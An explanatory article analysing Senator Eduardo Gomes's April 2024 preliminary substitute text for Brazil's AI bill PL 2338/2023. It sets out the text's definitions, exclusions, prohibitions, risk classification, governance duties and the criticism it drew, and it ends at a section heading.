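# Eduardo Gomes's April 2024 preliminary text for Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

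## What Gomes presented and which systems it covered

PL 2338/2023 is a bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil, in both private business and government. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in 2023. On 24 April 2024 Senator Eduardo Gomes presented a preliminary text and asked the public for comments. As rapporteur of the Senate's Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA), Gomes examined the AI bills and proposed the wording on which the committee would vote. His text had no legal force, but was a proposed substitute that would replace the bill's entire wording and nine related bills.

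### Where the text came from

Two of the ten bills mattered most. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck wrote the older one, PL 21/2020, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed it. In his *Parecer* (2024), the formal report that came in June, after the preliminary text, Gomes wrote that the bill had ten articles, mostly principles, and left regulation to bodies with technical competence in each sector.

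The Senate wanted a more detailed bill, and in 2022 Pacheco set up a commission of jurists to write a substitute for PL 21/2020 and two Senate bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. It worked from 30 March to 7 December, heard 54 speakers in twelve public hearings, received 103 written submissions and produced a report of more than 900 pages. Pacheco introduced most of the report's draft law as PL 2338/2023, whose 45 articles cover the rights of affected people, risk classes, duties, liability and penalties.

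The Senate created the CTIA, chaired by Senator Carlos Viana, on 15 August 2023, and from then on considered all the AI bills before it together. The committee heard 83 speakers in 14 sessions that October and November. Gomes later spoke of "more than 140" public hearings, far more than his own report records, and he may have meant 14. Gomes described the preliminary text as a synthesis of the Chamber's bill and the jurists' bill.

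### The session of 24 April

Senado Federal's *15ª* (2024), the transcript of the committee's fifteenth meeting, covers about an hour of mostly friendly speeches. Gomes presented what he read out as a "still provisional" view of the contributions received so far, and said he expected criticism. It was not a formal report, which under the Senate's rules would have analysed each bill and recommended a vote.

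Gomes called the proposal "pro-innovation and protective of rights" and said it blended the United Kingdom's approach, President Biden's executive order on AI, European regulation and others. In the June report, he credited the British and American models with the idea of sector regulators who cooperate under some central coordination. The European contribution lies mainly in the risk classes. ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), a set of comments from a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, called the whole text a version of the European law.

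Gomes also asked for a "living law" (*lei viva*) that could keep rights and duties up to date while still giving legal certainty, though he admitted that he knew of no ready form for it in Brazilian law. Senator Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, described one possible version, with a fixed part, such as the protection of the individual and the method for assessing risk, and a technical part that would need constant review. The preliminary text went some way in that direction by leaving much to later regulation, including the details of which systems count as high-risk.

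Alexandre Padilha, the minister who handled the government's relations with Congress, arrived partway through. He said that ministries naturally saw the subject differently, but he promised a single contribution from the government, which his ministry would coordinate with the president's chief-of-staff and communications offices. He wanted Congress to finish voting that year, while Brazil held the G20 presidency. He also pointed out that Gomes had been the previous government's leader in Congress, and took this as a sign that AI did not divide government from opposition.

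At the end of the meeting, Gomes proposed taking comments until 8 or 9 May. Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the official minutes, gives the deadline as 8 May. That left two weeks, including a public holiday. ITS Rio complained that this was too short for a full analysis, limited its comments to a few points and asked for a proper calendar of consultations.

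The best public copy of Gomes's wording is in Instituto Alana's *Inteligência Artificial para a prioridade absoluta dos direitos e do melhor interesse* (2024), comments in which the children's rights organisation sets his articles beside its own proposals. Alana dated the text 25 April, but the preliminary text is already attached to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 15ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), the result sheet that the Senate generated on the afternoon of 24 April.

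### What counted as an AI system

Article 4, the list of definitions, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data or information it receives, how to produce results that can influence a virtual or real environment. The system could have any degree of autonomy, and its objectives could be explicit or implicit. The article named predictions, recommendations and decisions as the main kinds of result but allowed others.

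Because the definition requires that a system "infers", a payroll program that applies a fixed formula probably falls outside it, while a program that has learned from past cases to flag suspicious payments falls inside. The definition is still very wide. In June, Gomes listed spelling correctors, antivirus programs, spam filters and most video games as AI uses too trivial to need specific regulation, but the April text did not exclude them as a group. Their makers would have had to rely on a low risk class, or on the regulator's power to simplify or waive the preliminary assessment, the self-assessment that determines a system's risk class.

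Three further definitions picked out kinds of AI with duties of their own:

- A **foundation model** was a model trained on large-scale data, designed for a variety of results and adaptable to different tasks, including tasks for which nobody had specifically developed or trained it.
- A **general-purpose system** was an AI system that people could use and adapt for general functions, including unplanned ones, and could build into other AI systems.
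- **Generative AI** was a model specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code.

The categories of foundation model, generative AI and general-purpose system overlap. A large language model is a foundation model because of how its developer trained it and generative AI because of what it produces, and the chatbot built on it is likely to be a general-purpose system. A narrow voice-cloning tool could be generative without being either of the others. Article 4 gave no number for "large-scale", so the developer of a mid-sized model would have had to guess whether it qualified. The answer could also affect whether the law covered a system at all, because two of the exclusions in Article 1 did not apply when one of these three kinds of AI was involved.

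### Who was who

Article 4 then sorted the people and organisations around a system into roles. Each could be a natural or legal person, public or private.

The text defined a developer (*desenvolvedor*) as anyone who built an AI system, or had one built, to put it on the market or use it in a service under their own name or brand. A supplier (*fornecedor*) was anyone who made a system available and distributed it for someone else to operate. Both definitions applied whether the system was free or paid for. A deployer (*aplicador*) was anyone who used a system in their own name or for their own benefit. The deployer definition also covered configuring, managing or maintaining the system and supplying data for its operation and monitoring.

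Under the preliminary text, a software house that builds a tool for ranking job applicants would be the developer, a reseller that distributes it the supplier, and a supermarket chain that uses it to hire cashiers the deployer. A company could have more than one role. A bank that commissions its own credit model and offers loans through it under its own brand, for example, would be both developer and deployer. A job applicant ranked by the hiring tool would instead be an affected person, which Article 4 defined as anyone on whom an AI system has a direct or indirect impact.

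The preliminary text used "AI agents" to mean developers, suppliers and deployers of AI systems, not autonomous software. It also included "other agents" in the value chain and governance of these systems, on terms that later regulation would define, so a data-labelling firm or cloud host could not have told from the law alone whether it was covered.

The deployer (*aplicador*) was the role most open to misunderstanding. Idec (2024), a consumer association, took the *aplicador* to be the technology's final user, a vulnerable party who needs protection. Under Gomes's definition, the supermarket was an *aplicador* and had duties as one. The wording gives some support to both readings, since a self-employed translator who uses a chatbot for paid work also uses it "in their own name or benefit".

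Several other definitions matter later in the text. "Relevant legal effects", which triggered some of the stronger rights, were defined as impacts on the fundamental rights and freedoms in Articles 5 to 8 of the Constitution. Discrimination included indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule or criterion disadvantages a particular group. The text distinguished biometric identification, which aims to recognise a person or group by physical, physiological or behavioural traits, from biometric authentication, which compares a person's data with a stored template to confirm who they are. The drafting was still rough. In the copy that Instituto Alana reproduced, the numbering jumps from XXI to XXXII and then repeats itself, and the definition of the algorithmic impact assessment, the study of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, lacks its opening words.

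### The four exclusions

A system could meet the definition and still escape the law. Article 1 set out four exclusions.

| Outside the law | Limits |
|---|---|
| Systems that a natural person uses for exclusively private, non-economic purposes | The special section on foundation, general-purpose and generative AI still applied |
| Systems developed and used exclusively for national defence | Both development and use had to be exclusively for defence |
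| Testing, development and research that do not reach the market | Other laws still applied, in particular the Consumer Defence Code and the data protection law |
| Open and free standards and formats | High-risk systems stayed covered, and so did anything within the special section on foundation, general-purpose and generative AI |

The private-use exclusion would have exempted someone using a recognition program to sort family photographs, but not someone sorting photographs for paying clients. The defence exclusion is hard to reconcile with Article 13, which set detailed rules for autonomous weapons and referred to military objectives and the Geneva Conventions. If the law did not cover weapons developed and used only for defence, those rules could have applied only to other weapons, such as those used by police. Gomes presumably did not intend that, but the text did not resolve the problem.

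Gomes described the research exclusion more narrowly than his text did. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he told the committee that the new exception covered systems under research and development in a controlled environment, provided that they were not high-risk. The written exclusion had no such proviso. A hospital testing a high-risk experimental diagnostic system would have been subject to the bill under his spoken description, but exempt under the text for as long as the work remained research and the system stayed off the market. A court would have had only the text to apply. Article 17 also required governance measures from a system's initial conception, when the research exclusion would normally still apply. A developer who intended to sell a system could not easily have told which provision took precedence.

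ITS Rio, by contrast, criticized the same exclusion as too narrow. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts systems "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. It argued that Gomes's text would subject a scientific tool to all the rules once it reached the market, even if only researchers used it. The institute proposed keeping such tools exempt as long as their purpose remained exclusively scientific. The two texts do differ, but perhaps less than ITS Rio suggested, because the European phrase it quoted refers to putting a system into service and does not mention sale. Instituto Alana accepted the exclusion but wanted environmental law added to the statutes that still applied, arguing that testing alone can have a significant environmental impact.

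### The dispute over open formats

The fourth exclusion drew the sharpest objection and is also the hardest to read. In his speech, Gomes described it as an exception for "free and open software", but the wording in the article was "open and free standards and formats". A format is a specification for storing or exchanging something, such as the file layout in which a developer saves a trained model. Free software is code that its licence lets others use, change and pass on. Software can be free or proprietary whether or not its formats are open. The article's wording also does not work grammatically, since a format is not a kind of AI system. Idec inserted the words "based on" in square brackets to make sense of it. On that reading, a company could have tried to exempt a closed commercial product from the law by building it on open formats.

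Idec had a similar concern. It supported encouraging open standards because they help systems work together, but argued that the exclusion would leave consumers unprotected when an open system caused harm. It also argued that firms might choose open formats to avoid legal responsibility, leading to worse and less safe products. Idec added that open systems produce biased results, deepfakes and misuse of personal data much as proprietary ones do. It asked Gomes to delete the exclusion entirely.

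Idec's objection is partly overstated. A deepfake generator is generative AI, so the exclusion's own limits would have kept it under the special section. Consumers would also have kept some protection, since Idec itself said elsewhere in the same submission that the Consumer Defence Code undoubtedly applies to consumer relations, with strict liability along the whole supply chain. They would have lost whatever the new law added for systems below high risk, such as notice that they were dealing with an AI system. Idec's case is stronger on incentives. The exclusion applied only to systems that were not high-risk, but the preliminary assessment that established a system's risk class was itself a duty under the law from which the system claimed exemption. A firm that wrongly thought itself exempt would have had no reason to do the assessment that could correct it.

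Gomes is not known to have replied directly to Idec. The closest he came to a defence was at the April session, two weeks before Idec wrote, when he explained that various sectors had asked for new exceptions and that he had included them to reduce the regulatory burden.

### The undefined "operator"

Some later articles referred to operators, a role that Article 4 had left out. Article 18 assigned the special duties for high-risk systems to AI agents who "supply or operate" them. Article 13 made "operators" responsible for the lawful use of autonomous weapons. Idec's proposed rewrite of Article 32, on liability for damage, also uses "supplier or operator". Idec gave no reason for adding a new role, so the phrase probably came from Gomes's draft.

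The word "operator" was most likely left over from Pacheco's bill. In the first version of his *Parecer* (2024), Gomes summarised that bill's liability chapter as dealing with "suppliers or operators" of AI systems. He seems to have replaced the operator with the deployer in the definitions but missed some other places where the old term or its verb appeared. This cannot explain Article 13, because its rules on autonomous weapons were not in Pacheco's bill. In that article, "operators" may just mean the people who control the weapon.

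Most readers of the law could sensibly have treated "operator" as "deployer", because Article 4 defined a supplier as someone who provides a system for a third party to operate, and that third party is normally the deployer. It is less clear how the law treated developers. A software house that built a high-risk tool and sold it directly to users would arguably have "supplied" it and so fallen under Article 18. But if it handed the tool to a separate distributor, it would have neither distributed it to users nor operated it, and could have argued that the special duties belonged to someone else.

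## How a system's risk class would be decided

Under Chapter III of the preliminary text, a company whose system was covered had to find out which of three risk groups it belonged to. Nobody could use a system that posed an excessive risk, and the heaviest duties applied to high-risk systems. All other systems, which would have included most AI, fell into a third group that the text did not name. ITS Rio called it a residual category and counted more than 20 obligations that applied even there.

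### The preliminary assessment

Article 12 required AI agents to carry out a preliminary assessment before they marketed a system or used it in a service. They had to apply the criteria in Chapter III and good practice in their sector, and keep a record whatever the result. It did not require them to file the record or wait for approval. The supplier of a general-purpose system also had to check it against the high-risk purposes and criteria, presumably because a customer might use it for any of those purposes.

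*Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) had made only the supplier responsible for the assessment, and it defined the supplier as whoever developed the system. Gomes extended the responsibility to all AI agents. That makes some sense, because risk often depends on use. The same text-sorting program may handle restaurant reviews for one customer and welfare claims for another. But Article 12 did not say whether the developer, the supplier and the deployer each needed an assessment or could share one.

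Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024), a letter from 24 business associations, counted the assessment as part of an excessive governance burden. The complaint seems exaggerated for this step alone, since Article 12 prescribed no length or method and the competent authority could simplify or waive the assessment in cases it defined. The worry that self-assessment would be too lenient is at least as serious, because a company has an interest in giving its own product a low risk rating. Pacheco's bill had expressly allowed for penalties for a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment. Gomes left those words out of Article 12, though the general sanctions elsewhere in his text might have covered the same conduct.

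### The six prohibitions

Article 13 prohibited the implementation and use of AI systems that:

1. use subliminal techniques with the aim or effect of inducing people to behave in ways that endanger their own or others' health or safety;
2. exploit vulnerabilities, such as those linked to age, disability or socioeconomic situation, to induce behaviour that harms health or safety;
3. let public authorities give people a universal score, based on social behaviour or personality, that illegitimately or disproportionately determines access to goods, services and public policies;
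4. enable or facilitate the production or spread of material showing child sexual abuse or exploitation;
5. assess the personality, characteristics or past behaviour of people or groups to estimate their risk of committing a crime or other offence, or of reoffending;
6. are autonomous weapons of certain kinds, described below.

Pacheco's bill had only three prohibitions, on subliminal techniques, exploiting vulnerabilities and government scoring. Gomes doubled the number but narrowed the first two, which concern manipulation. Pacheco's rules also covered behaviour contrary to the law's founding principles, including consumer protection, while Gomes's covered only harm to health or safety. An app that manipulated people into ruinous loans would arguably have broken the old rules, but probably not the new ones.

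The prohibition on child abuse material did not mention intent, so, read literally, it covered any general image generator that someone could misuse to make such material, no matter how hard the developer had tried to prevent it. Gomes's text referred only to "child" sexual abuse (*infantil*), and Instituto Alana wanted it to name adolescents as well, because fake nude images of teenagers were already circulating in Brazilian schools. Alana also asked for a new prohibition on profiling children and adolescents to target advertising at them.

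The digital rights network Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), writing jointly with the anti-facial-recognition campaign #TireMeuRostoDaSuaMira ("take my face out of your sights"), objected that Article 13 covered only implementation and use. A company could arguably have developed a prohibited system in Brazil and sold it abroad. The network asked Gomes to add development and distribution. The lawyer Patricia Peck warned that the list's open wording created uncertainty, since whether a use is unacceptable depends heavily on its context. She made this point in *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, a set of slides for a Senate hearing that may concern a later version.

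### Autonomous weapons

Article 13 defined autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It prohibited only those that did not allow meaningful human control, had unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or would violate international humanitarian law if used.

Meaningful human control meant that the person in charge could do five things:

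- limit where and for how long the weapon operated;
- approve decisions about the operational context, with enough awareness of the situation;
- ensure that it identified, selected and engaged targets reliably and predictably;
- stop it from changing the mission's parameters without human validation;
- supervise it constantly, and interrupt or disable it when necessary.

The text also required a technical and legal review before anyone developed, produced, acquired or used a lethal autonomous weapon. The review had to examine the weapon's design, performance, intended use and limits on targets, and whether it was compatible with international law.

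Under these demanding conditions, a police force that wanted to buy an armed drone would have had to carry out the review first. Critics still read Article 13 as a permission. Instituto Alana argued that, because the bill excluded defence, anything the article allowed would be allowed within Brazil, against its own population. Citing United Nations figures, it added that no country without a declared war has more homicide victims aged 19 or under than Brazil. Coalizão Direitos na Rede also noted the inconsistency between Article 13 and the defence exclusion, and argued that the subject needed a separate law after a proper public debate.

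Idec and Instituto Alana both proposed reducing the prohibition to the words "autonomous weapons systems", without conditions. Alana also proposed deleting the definition, which Idec would have kept. An unconditional prohibition would have settled the domestic question that worried both organisations. The Senate later moved closer to their position. The text it passed in December 2024 prohibited autonomous weapons, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

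### Facial recognition in public places

Article 14 prohibited remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, when it took place in real time and in spaces open to the public. It then allowed four exceptions:

1. Criminal investigations and proceedings, with a judge's prior, reasoned authorisation. There had to be reasonable signs that someone had taken part in an offence, no other way to obtain the evidence, and an offence above the least serious category.
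2. Searches for crime victims or missing people, and situations that gravely and imminently threatened someone's life or physical safety.
3. Investigating and stopping crimes caught in the act, if the maximum prison sentence exceeded two years.
4. Recapturing fugitive defendants, and enforcing arrest warrants and restrictive measures ordered by a court.

Every use also had to be proportionate, strictly necessary, and subject to due process and judicial control. The responsible official had to review the system's match.

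Gomes's prohibition was stricter than Pacheco's rule in one respect, because it reached beyond public security. It would have covered a shopping centre that scanned visitors for known shoplifters, for example. But his text was much looser for the police. Pacheco had required both a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation for every permitted use, so the police could not have relied on his exceptions until Congress passed that law. Gomes removed the need for a federal law and expressly required prior authorisation only for investigations and proceedings. He also added the exception for fugitives and warrants. Pacheco had wanted an official to review the match before taking any action against the person. Gomes kept the review but dropped the wording on when it had to happen.

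Idec complained that the exceptions were so broad that they nearly became the rule, and asked Gomes to delete all four. Coalizão Direitos na Rede also wanted them deleted. It mainly argued that a camera has to scan everyone who passes to find one person, so everyone else in the crowd would be scanned under any of the exceptions. It cited research that found more errors with Black people, especially Black women. It also cited two Brazilian incidents in which police in Bahia violently stopped a mother and son after a false match, and officers in Sergipe escorted an innocent football fan out of a full stadium. Sergipe then abandoned its system. Instituto Alana endorsed the coalition's position and stressed the risk to Black teenagers, whom the police already stop unjustly.

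The two incidents do not show how often such mistakes happen, but even a low error rate would make them hard to avoid in a large crowd. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would flag about four people at every match in a stadium with 40,000 spectators, so the timing of the human review matters a great deal.

The best argument for the exceptions is the search for a missing child or a kidnapping victim, where a few hours may decide the outcome. Idec's proposal to delete all the exceptions would have ruled out this use. Its criticism applies much more strongly to the exception for warrants. Courts issue warrants all the time, so the police could have kept cameras running permanently, comparing everyone who passed against a list of wanted people.

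Article 14 did not cover searches of recorded footage, because they do not happen in real time. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objected to biometric surveillance of public places whether live or not, but Idec's amendment would still have left out searches of recorded footage.

### The high-risk criteria

If a system was not prohibited, the next question was whether it was high-risk. Article 15 did not answer it directly, but told the SIA, the proposed network of regulators, to regulate high-risk systems on the basis of thirteen criteria. They fall into five types:

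- **Reach:** whether use is on a large scale, whether it affects a vulnerable group, and how easily the affected people can be identified.
- **Harm:** whether the system could restrict rights, freedoms or the use of a service; cause material, moral or discriminatory harm; produce results that are hard to reverse; seriously endanger health or physical safety; or damage the integrity of information and the democratic process.
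- **Record and control:** whether a similar system has caused harm before, and whether the system is hard to understand or audit.
- **Kind of technology:** whether it identifies people biometrically, and whether its general capabilities, particularly those of foundation, general-purpose and generative models, could cause systemic harm, for example to cybersecurity or elections.
- **Benefits:** how large and how likely the system's benefits are.

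Unlike the other criteria, the benefits criterion presumably counts against a high-risk label. Article 15 did not weight the criteria or say how many a system had to meet to be high-risk. A single criterion could hardly have been enough, because almost any system can restrict the use of some service.

Most of the criteria came from Pacheco's bill. Its Article 17 classified fourteen uses as high-risk, and the authority could add others that met at least one of nine criteria. Before adding a use, the authority had to consult the sector regulator, hold a public consultation and a hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact. Gomes instead based the whole classification on the criteria and required only a public consultation beforehand.

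### The list in Article 63

Gomes kept part of Pacheco's list of fourteen uses in Article 63, among the final and transitional provisions. The article required the SIA to regulate high-risk systems while "also" considering their use in fourteen contexts. Eight were much the same as before: education, employment, access to essential services, emergency calls, autonomous vehicles, police analysis of crime data, investigations by administrative authorities, and border control. Gomes changed the rest of the list more noticeably.

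| Use | Pacheco's bill | Preliminary text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety devices in critical infrastructure | High-risk | Considered where there was a risk to physical safety and of interrupting essential services |
| Individual credit rating | High-risk | Considered, except for detecting financial fraud |
| Help for judges with facts and law | High-risk | Considered where it put individual freedoms and the democratic state at risk |
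| Health care | High-risk | Considered for diagnosis and procedures where there was a risk to physical safety |
| Biometric systems | All identification high-risk | Considered for emotion recognition; identification was a criterion in Article 15 |
| Predicting whether a person will offend | High-risk | Prohibited by Article 13 |
| Large-scale recommendation of content to maximise engagement | Not listed | Considered |

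The rules on predicting offences conflicted. Article 13 prohibited assessing people to estimate their risk of offending, but Article 63 treated predictions of offences from personal profiles, made during administrative investigations, as a candidate for the high-risk class. The list in Pacheco's bill had covered both practices, and Gomes evidently moved only the first to the prohibitions.

Article 63 is ambiguous, but it was probably not meant as a provisional list that would apply until the SIA wrote its own. Pacheco's bill had said that the listed systems "are considered" high-risk, whereas Gomes only gave the SIA matters to take into account. However, Article 63 also mentioned "exceptions to the high-risk list", which makes most sense if the listed uses are high-risk by default.

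The timetable made this matter less at first, because most of the law would have taken effect 730 days after publication, while the chapter on the SIA would have applied at once. Regulators would therefore have had about two years to issue rules. The text did not specify what would happen if they were late. The prohibitions in Articles 13 and 14 would have applied after 180 days, about eighteen months before Article 12 required anyone to check whether a system fell under them.

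Before Gomes spoke, the senator presiding over the April session argued for leaving details open. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), he warned that today's terms would be outdated in three to five years and compared AI law with environmental law, which he said always arrives late. Fórum Empresarial welcomed the "more dynamic" high-risk parameters for similar reasons.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede thought that this flexibility served companies that found the duties burdensome, and that it would give Brazilians weaker guarantees than Europeans. It wanted the law to name ten uses and keep the criteria for adding others. Its main example was health care, where it cited software that had calculated kidney function differently for Black patients and left them at the end of the transplant queue for years. Such a delay is surely a risk to physical safety, so Article 63 would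 have covered it anyway. The network had a stronger argument that hospital management and patient care are hard to separate. A scheduling program that repeatedly postpones appointments may also harm patients, but its supplier could plausibly have denied any risk to their physical safety.

ITS Rio objected to both fixed lists and general risk classes. It argued that legislators should not label uses prohibited or high-risk without evidence of how likely and how serious the harm was, and it saw no sign of such an analysis. It proposed regular reviews in each sector to set the grades of risk and the corresponding duties. This is a much stronger argument against Article 13, which fixed the prohibitions in the law, than against Article 15, which left the high-risk class to later regulation, with a role for sector regulators. But sector reviews would have taken time, and a person refused a job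 or a benefit in the meantime would have had no high-risk rules to rely on. A later substitute, quoted in Senado Federal's *Emenda aditiva ao art.14, do substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338*, put a high-risk list back into the law.

### Reclassification and petitions

Under Article 12, the competent authority could work with the other SIA bodies to change the risk class an agent had given its system, after notifying the agent and allowing it a full defence. It could also order an algorithmic impact assessment if it gave reasons. Peck warned that possible reclassification makes long-term investment in AI less certain. That is true, but without this power a company's favourable classification of its own product would have stood unless a court intervened.

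Article 16 let the SIA specify and update the list of high-risk systems. An agent who thought a system was not high-risk could send the authorities a reasoned petition with its preliminary assessment. The article set no deadline for a reply and did not say whether the high-risk duties applied in the meantime. It also did not offer a similar petition to people who thought a company had put a system in too low a risk class.

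### A bank's credit score, step by step

A bank might train a model on past borrowers to estimate whether applicants will repay a loan. As developer and deployer, the bank would have to make and record a preliminary assessment before using the model. If it bought the scores from a credit bureau instead, both firms would be AI agents, and it would be unclear whether one assessment was enough.

Most of the prohibitions clearly would not apply. The one on scoring covered only public authorities, and a state-owned bank that scored people only for its own loans would hardly be giving them a universal score. The prohibition on predicting offences is harder to rule out, because it was not limited to the police and fraud is a crime. Read literally, it would cover a model that rates applicants by their risk of committing fraud. Gomes cannot have intended that, since Article 63 expressly excluded fraud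 detection from the high-risk list. Article 14 would not apply even if customers unlocked the bank's app with their faces, because that is authentication and does not take place in a public space.

Several of the high-risk criteria fit well. The bank scores people on a large scale, it knows exactly who they are, and a low score can deny them a service. There is also evidence that similar systems discriminate. Idec cited research on the credit bureau Serasa Experian, whose scoring used the first three digits of applicants' postcodes. The study found an 83 per cent correlation with where non-white people live. However, the bank could point to the benefits criterion and argue that its model lets it lend to people whom a cruder method would reject.

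A cautious bank would have recorded the system as high-risk, especially since Article 63 named credit rating. A less cautious bank could have argued against that classification, at least until the SIA issued its rules, because Article 12 told agents to use the criteria "in this chapter", and Article 63 was in a different chapter and addressed to the SIA. The authority could have rejected that argument and reclassified the system. Once the rules listed credit scoring, the bank could still have petitioned about a model that only detected fraud or only rated companies.

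Idec objected that Article 15 did not mention credit scoring, even though such systems are opaque and often discriminate, and proposed adding it as a fourteenth criterion. Idec overlooked Article 63, which already required the SIA to consider credit rating. But the preliminary text did weaken the treatment of credit rating, which had been high-risk outright in Pacheco's bill. Idec's amendment would not have restored that status, since the SIA would still have had to weigh credit scoring against the other criteria. The list proposed by Coalizão Direitos na Rede would have restored it by declaring credit rating high-risk in the law itself.

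## What developers and deployers would owe, and what affected people could demand

The text set some duties for every system the law covered, more for high-risk systems, and further duties for public bodies using high-risk systems. Foundation models had a separate list of duties, which would have applied 180 days after publication, well before the other duties and the rights of affected people.

### Duties for every system

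Article 17, in the copy that Instituto Alana reproduced, required all AI agents to set up internal processes that kept their systems safe and respected people's rights. At a minimum, they had to be open about using AI in dealings with people and about how they governed it, especially how they reduced bias. They also needed information security that protected data from corruption and kept tests accurate. Staff who operated a system had to receive training. These duties applied from the start of a system's design until its retirement.

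These duties would have applied even to a bakery that took orders through a chatbot. The competent authority could have relaxed the minimum measures based on the number of people affected and the developer or deployer's size and share of the national market. Any relief for small firms would therefore have depended on rules that had not yet been written.

### Additional duties for high-risk systems

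Under Article 18, agents who supplied or "operated" a high-risk system, a term the text left undefined, also had to:

- appoint a governance officer (*encarregado*), a person or committee who dealt with affected people and regulators and supervised the system's responsible use;
- document how the system worked and the decisions behind its design and use;
- log its operation automatically, so that someone could check its accuracy and look for discriminatory results;
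- test its reliability to a level that suited the sector;
- record how far automated sources and human supervision had contributed to its results;
- manage data so as to reduce bias, preferably with a diverse design team;
- make its results explainable, within the limits of trade secrecy.

Human oversight had to cover normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The people responsible for it needed to understand the system's limits and be able to ignore or reverse its results and stop the system. A recruiter who saw only a ranked list of applicants, with no reasons and no way to change the order, would not have met that standard.

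Article 20 made suppliers responsible for a high-risk system's compliance with the whole governance chapter. Because the text defined a supplier as someone who distributes a system, a reseller might have been responsible for documents that only the developer could write.

Article 18 set no standard for training data. Instituto Alana proposed that the data be complete, free of errors and representative of the people affected, as in the European AI Act. No large dataset is free of errors, but asking for representative data was reasonable, because a model trained on few examples of a group tends to perform worse for that group.

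Fórum Empresarial called the governance duties dense, complex and costly, and argued that data protection, consumer, banking and health rules already reduced the risks. ITS Rio cited a European estimate that high-risk uses consume 4 to 5 per cent of available investment. It feared that successful start-ups would sell themselves to large companies, which can spread such costs more easily. The estimate concerns another law, but the worry is plausible because a governance officer costs a firm about the same however many customers it has. Gomes again responded by letting the authority relax the duties.

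### Labels on synthetic content

Article 19 required any system that generated synthetic content to attach an identifier, so that people could check the content's authenticity or trace its origin and later changes. A hidden watermark would have been enough, because the article did not require a visible notice. It also did not prohibit removing the identifier.

The article was in the section on high-risk systems, but its wording was not limited to them. It probably applied to all systems, since a narrower rule would have missed most image generators. The definition of synthetic content also included text, so even an email drafted by a chatbot would have needed an identifier. Rewording easily removes text watermarks, so the article's reference to the "state of the art" would have mattered a great deal here.

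### Public bodies

Before using a high-risk system that might discriminate or harm vulnerable groups, a public body would have to hold a public consultation. Article 21 would require it to disclose the system's purpose, data, general logic and test results. It would also have to log who used the system, in which case and why, and give citizens an easy way to get a human explanation and review. It would have to publish the preliminary assessments of all its AI systems, including those below high risk. Companies that run public services would have the same duties.

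A public body would have to stop using an AI system if an impact assessment found risks that the body could not remove or substantially reduce. The text set no such requirement for private companies.

Article 21 also barred public bodies' biometric systems from processing data on race, colour or ethnicity, unless a legal rule expressly allowed it. This would have hindered racial profiling, but it would also have made it harder to test facial recognition for racial bias, because comparing error rates between groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

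### The algorithmic impact assessment

If the preliminary assessment put a system in the high-risk class, Articles 22 to 28 required an algorithmic impact assessment. In practice, a company would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. **Choose the assessors.** They needed functional independence and technical, scientific, regulatory and legal knowledge. They could be employees, unless the authority required outsiders for that kind of case.
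2. **Identify the risks.** The assessors recorded known and foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, how likely and how serious the consequences were, and how many people they might affect. They also recorded the system's benefits and its logic.
3. **Plan how to reduce them.** This included training, and telling the public about the risks that remained.
4. **Involve affected groups.** The company had to do this whenever possible, depending on the risk and its own size. The authority could simplify or waive this step.
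5. **Publish the conclusions.** Trade secrets could stay out. The public documents would go into a database of high-risk systems that the authority had to create.
6. **Monitor and update.** The assessment continued throughout the system's life, with a new version at least after every significant change, again with public participation.

Assessors would also have to consider early, incomplete or even speculative evidence if the harm might be irreversible. A company that discovered an unexpected and significant risk after launch would have to tell the authorities and the people affected immediately.

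Article 22 also required agents to share both their impact assessments and their preliminary assessments with the authority, while Article 12 only required them to keep a record of the preliminary assessments. No article expressly required a company to finish the first impact assessment before launch, although covering the whole life cycle implies it.

Instituto Alana noticed that the list of things to record left out test results and the measures taken against risks. It also wanted companies to justify publicly anything they withheld as a trade secret. That would have been an easy and useful check, because the company would have decided, at least at first, what counted as secret. Fórum Empresarial listed the data protection impact report among companies' existing duties, but Article 27 allowed companies to do the two assessments together.

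### Foundation and general-purpose models

Article 29 required the developer of a foundation and general-purpose model to do eight things before release:

1. show through tests, with independent experts, that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and of spreading disinformation or hate speech;
2. document the risks it could not remove, and the model's environmental and social impacts;
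3. use only datasets that someone had collected and processed lawfully, under suitable data governance;
4. design the model for appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct it) and security;
5. apply standards that reduce energy use, resource use and waste;
6. write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies that build on the model;
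7. set up a quality management system;
8. register the model in a database under the authority's rules.

Developers would not have been exempt if they released the model under an open-source licence or built it into another product. The article set no minimum size, so a university spin-off with a modest model would have had the same duties as the largest companies, unless the authority simplified them. The duty to register would have started 180 days after the law's publication, so the authority would have needed the database ready by then.

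Suppliers who offered a foundation model as an online service would have to help their customers reduce risks for as long as the service ran. They could avoid this duty by handing over the model with adequate information about its data and development, or by restricting the service so that customers could comply without help.

Developers and suppliers of foundation, general-purpose and generative models would have had to keep technical documentation available to the authority for ten years after release. This rule covered developers of purely generative systems, such as narrow voice-cloning tools, even though Article 29 did not require anyone to write documentation for those systems. The special section was meant to cover generative AI, but it would have done little to control such tools.

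Instituto Alana also wanted developers to guarantee that a system would not encourage or teach illegal or harmful behaviour, citing a report of a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. No developer could honestly give such a guarantee for a general-purpose model. A duty to test for and reduce this danger would have been more workable, and the first requirement arguably already included one.

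### Serious incidents

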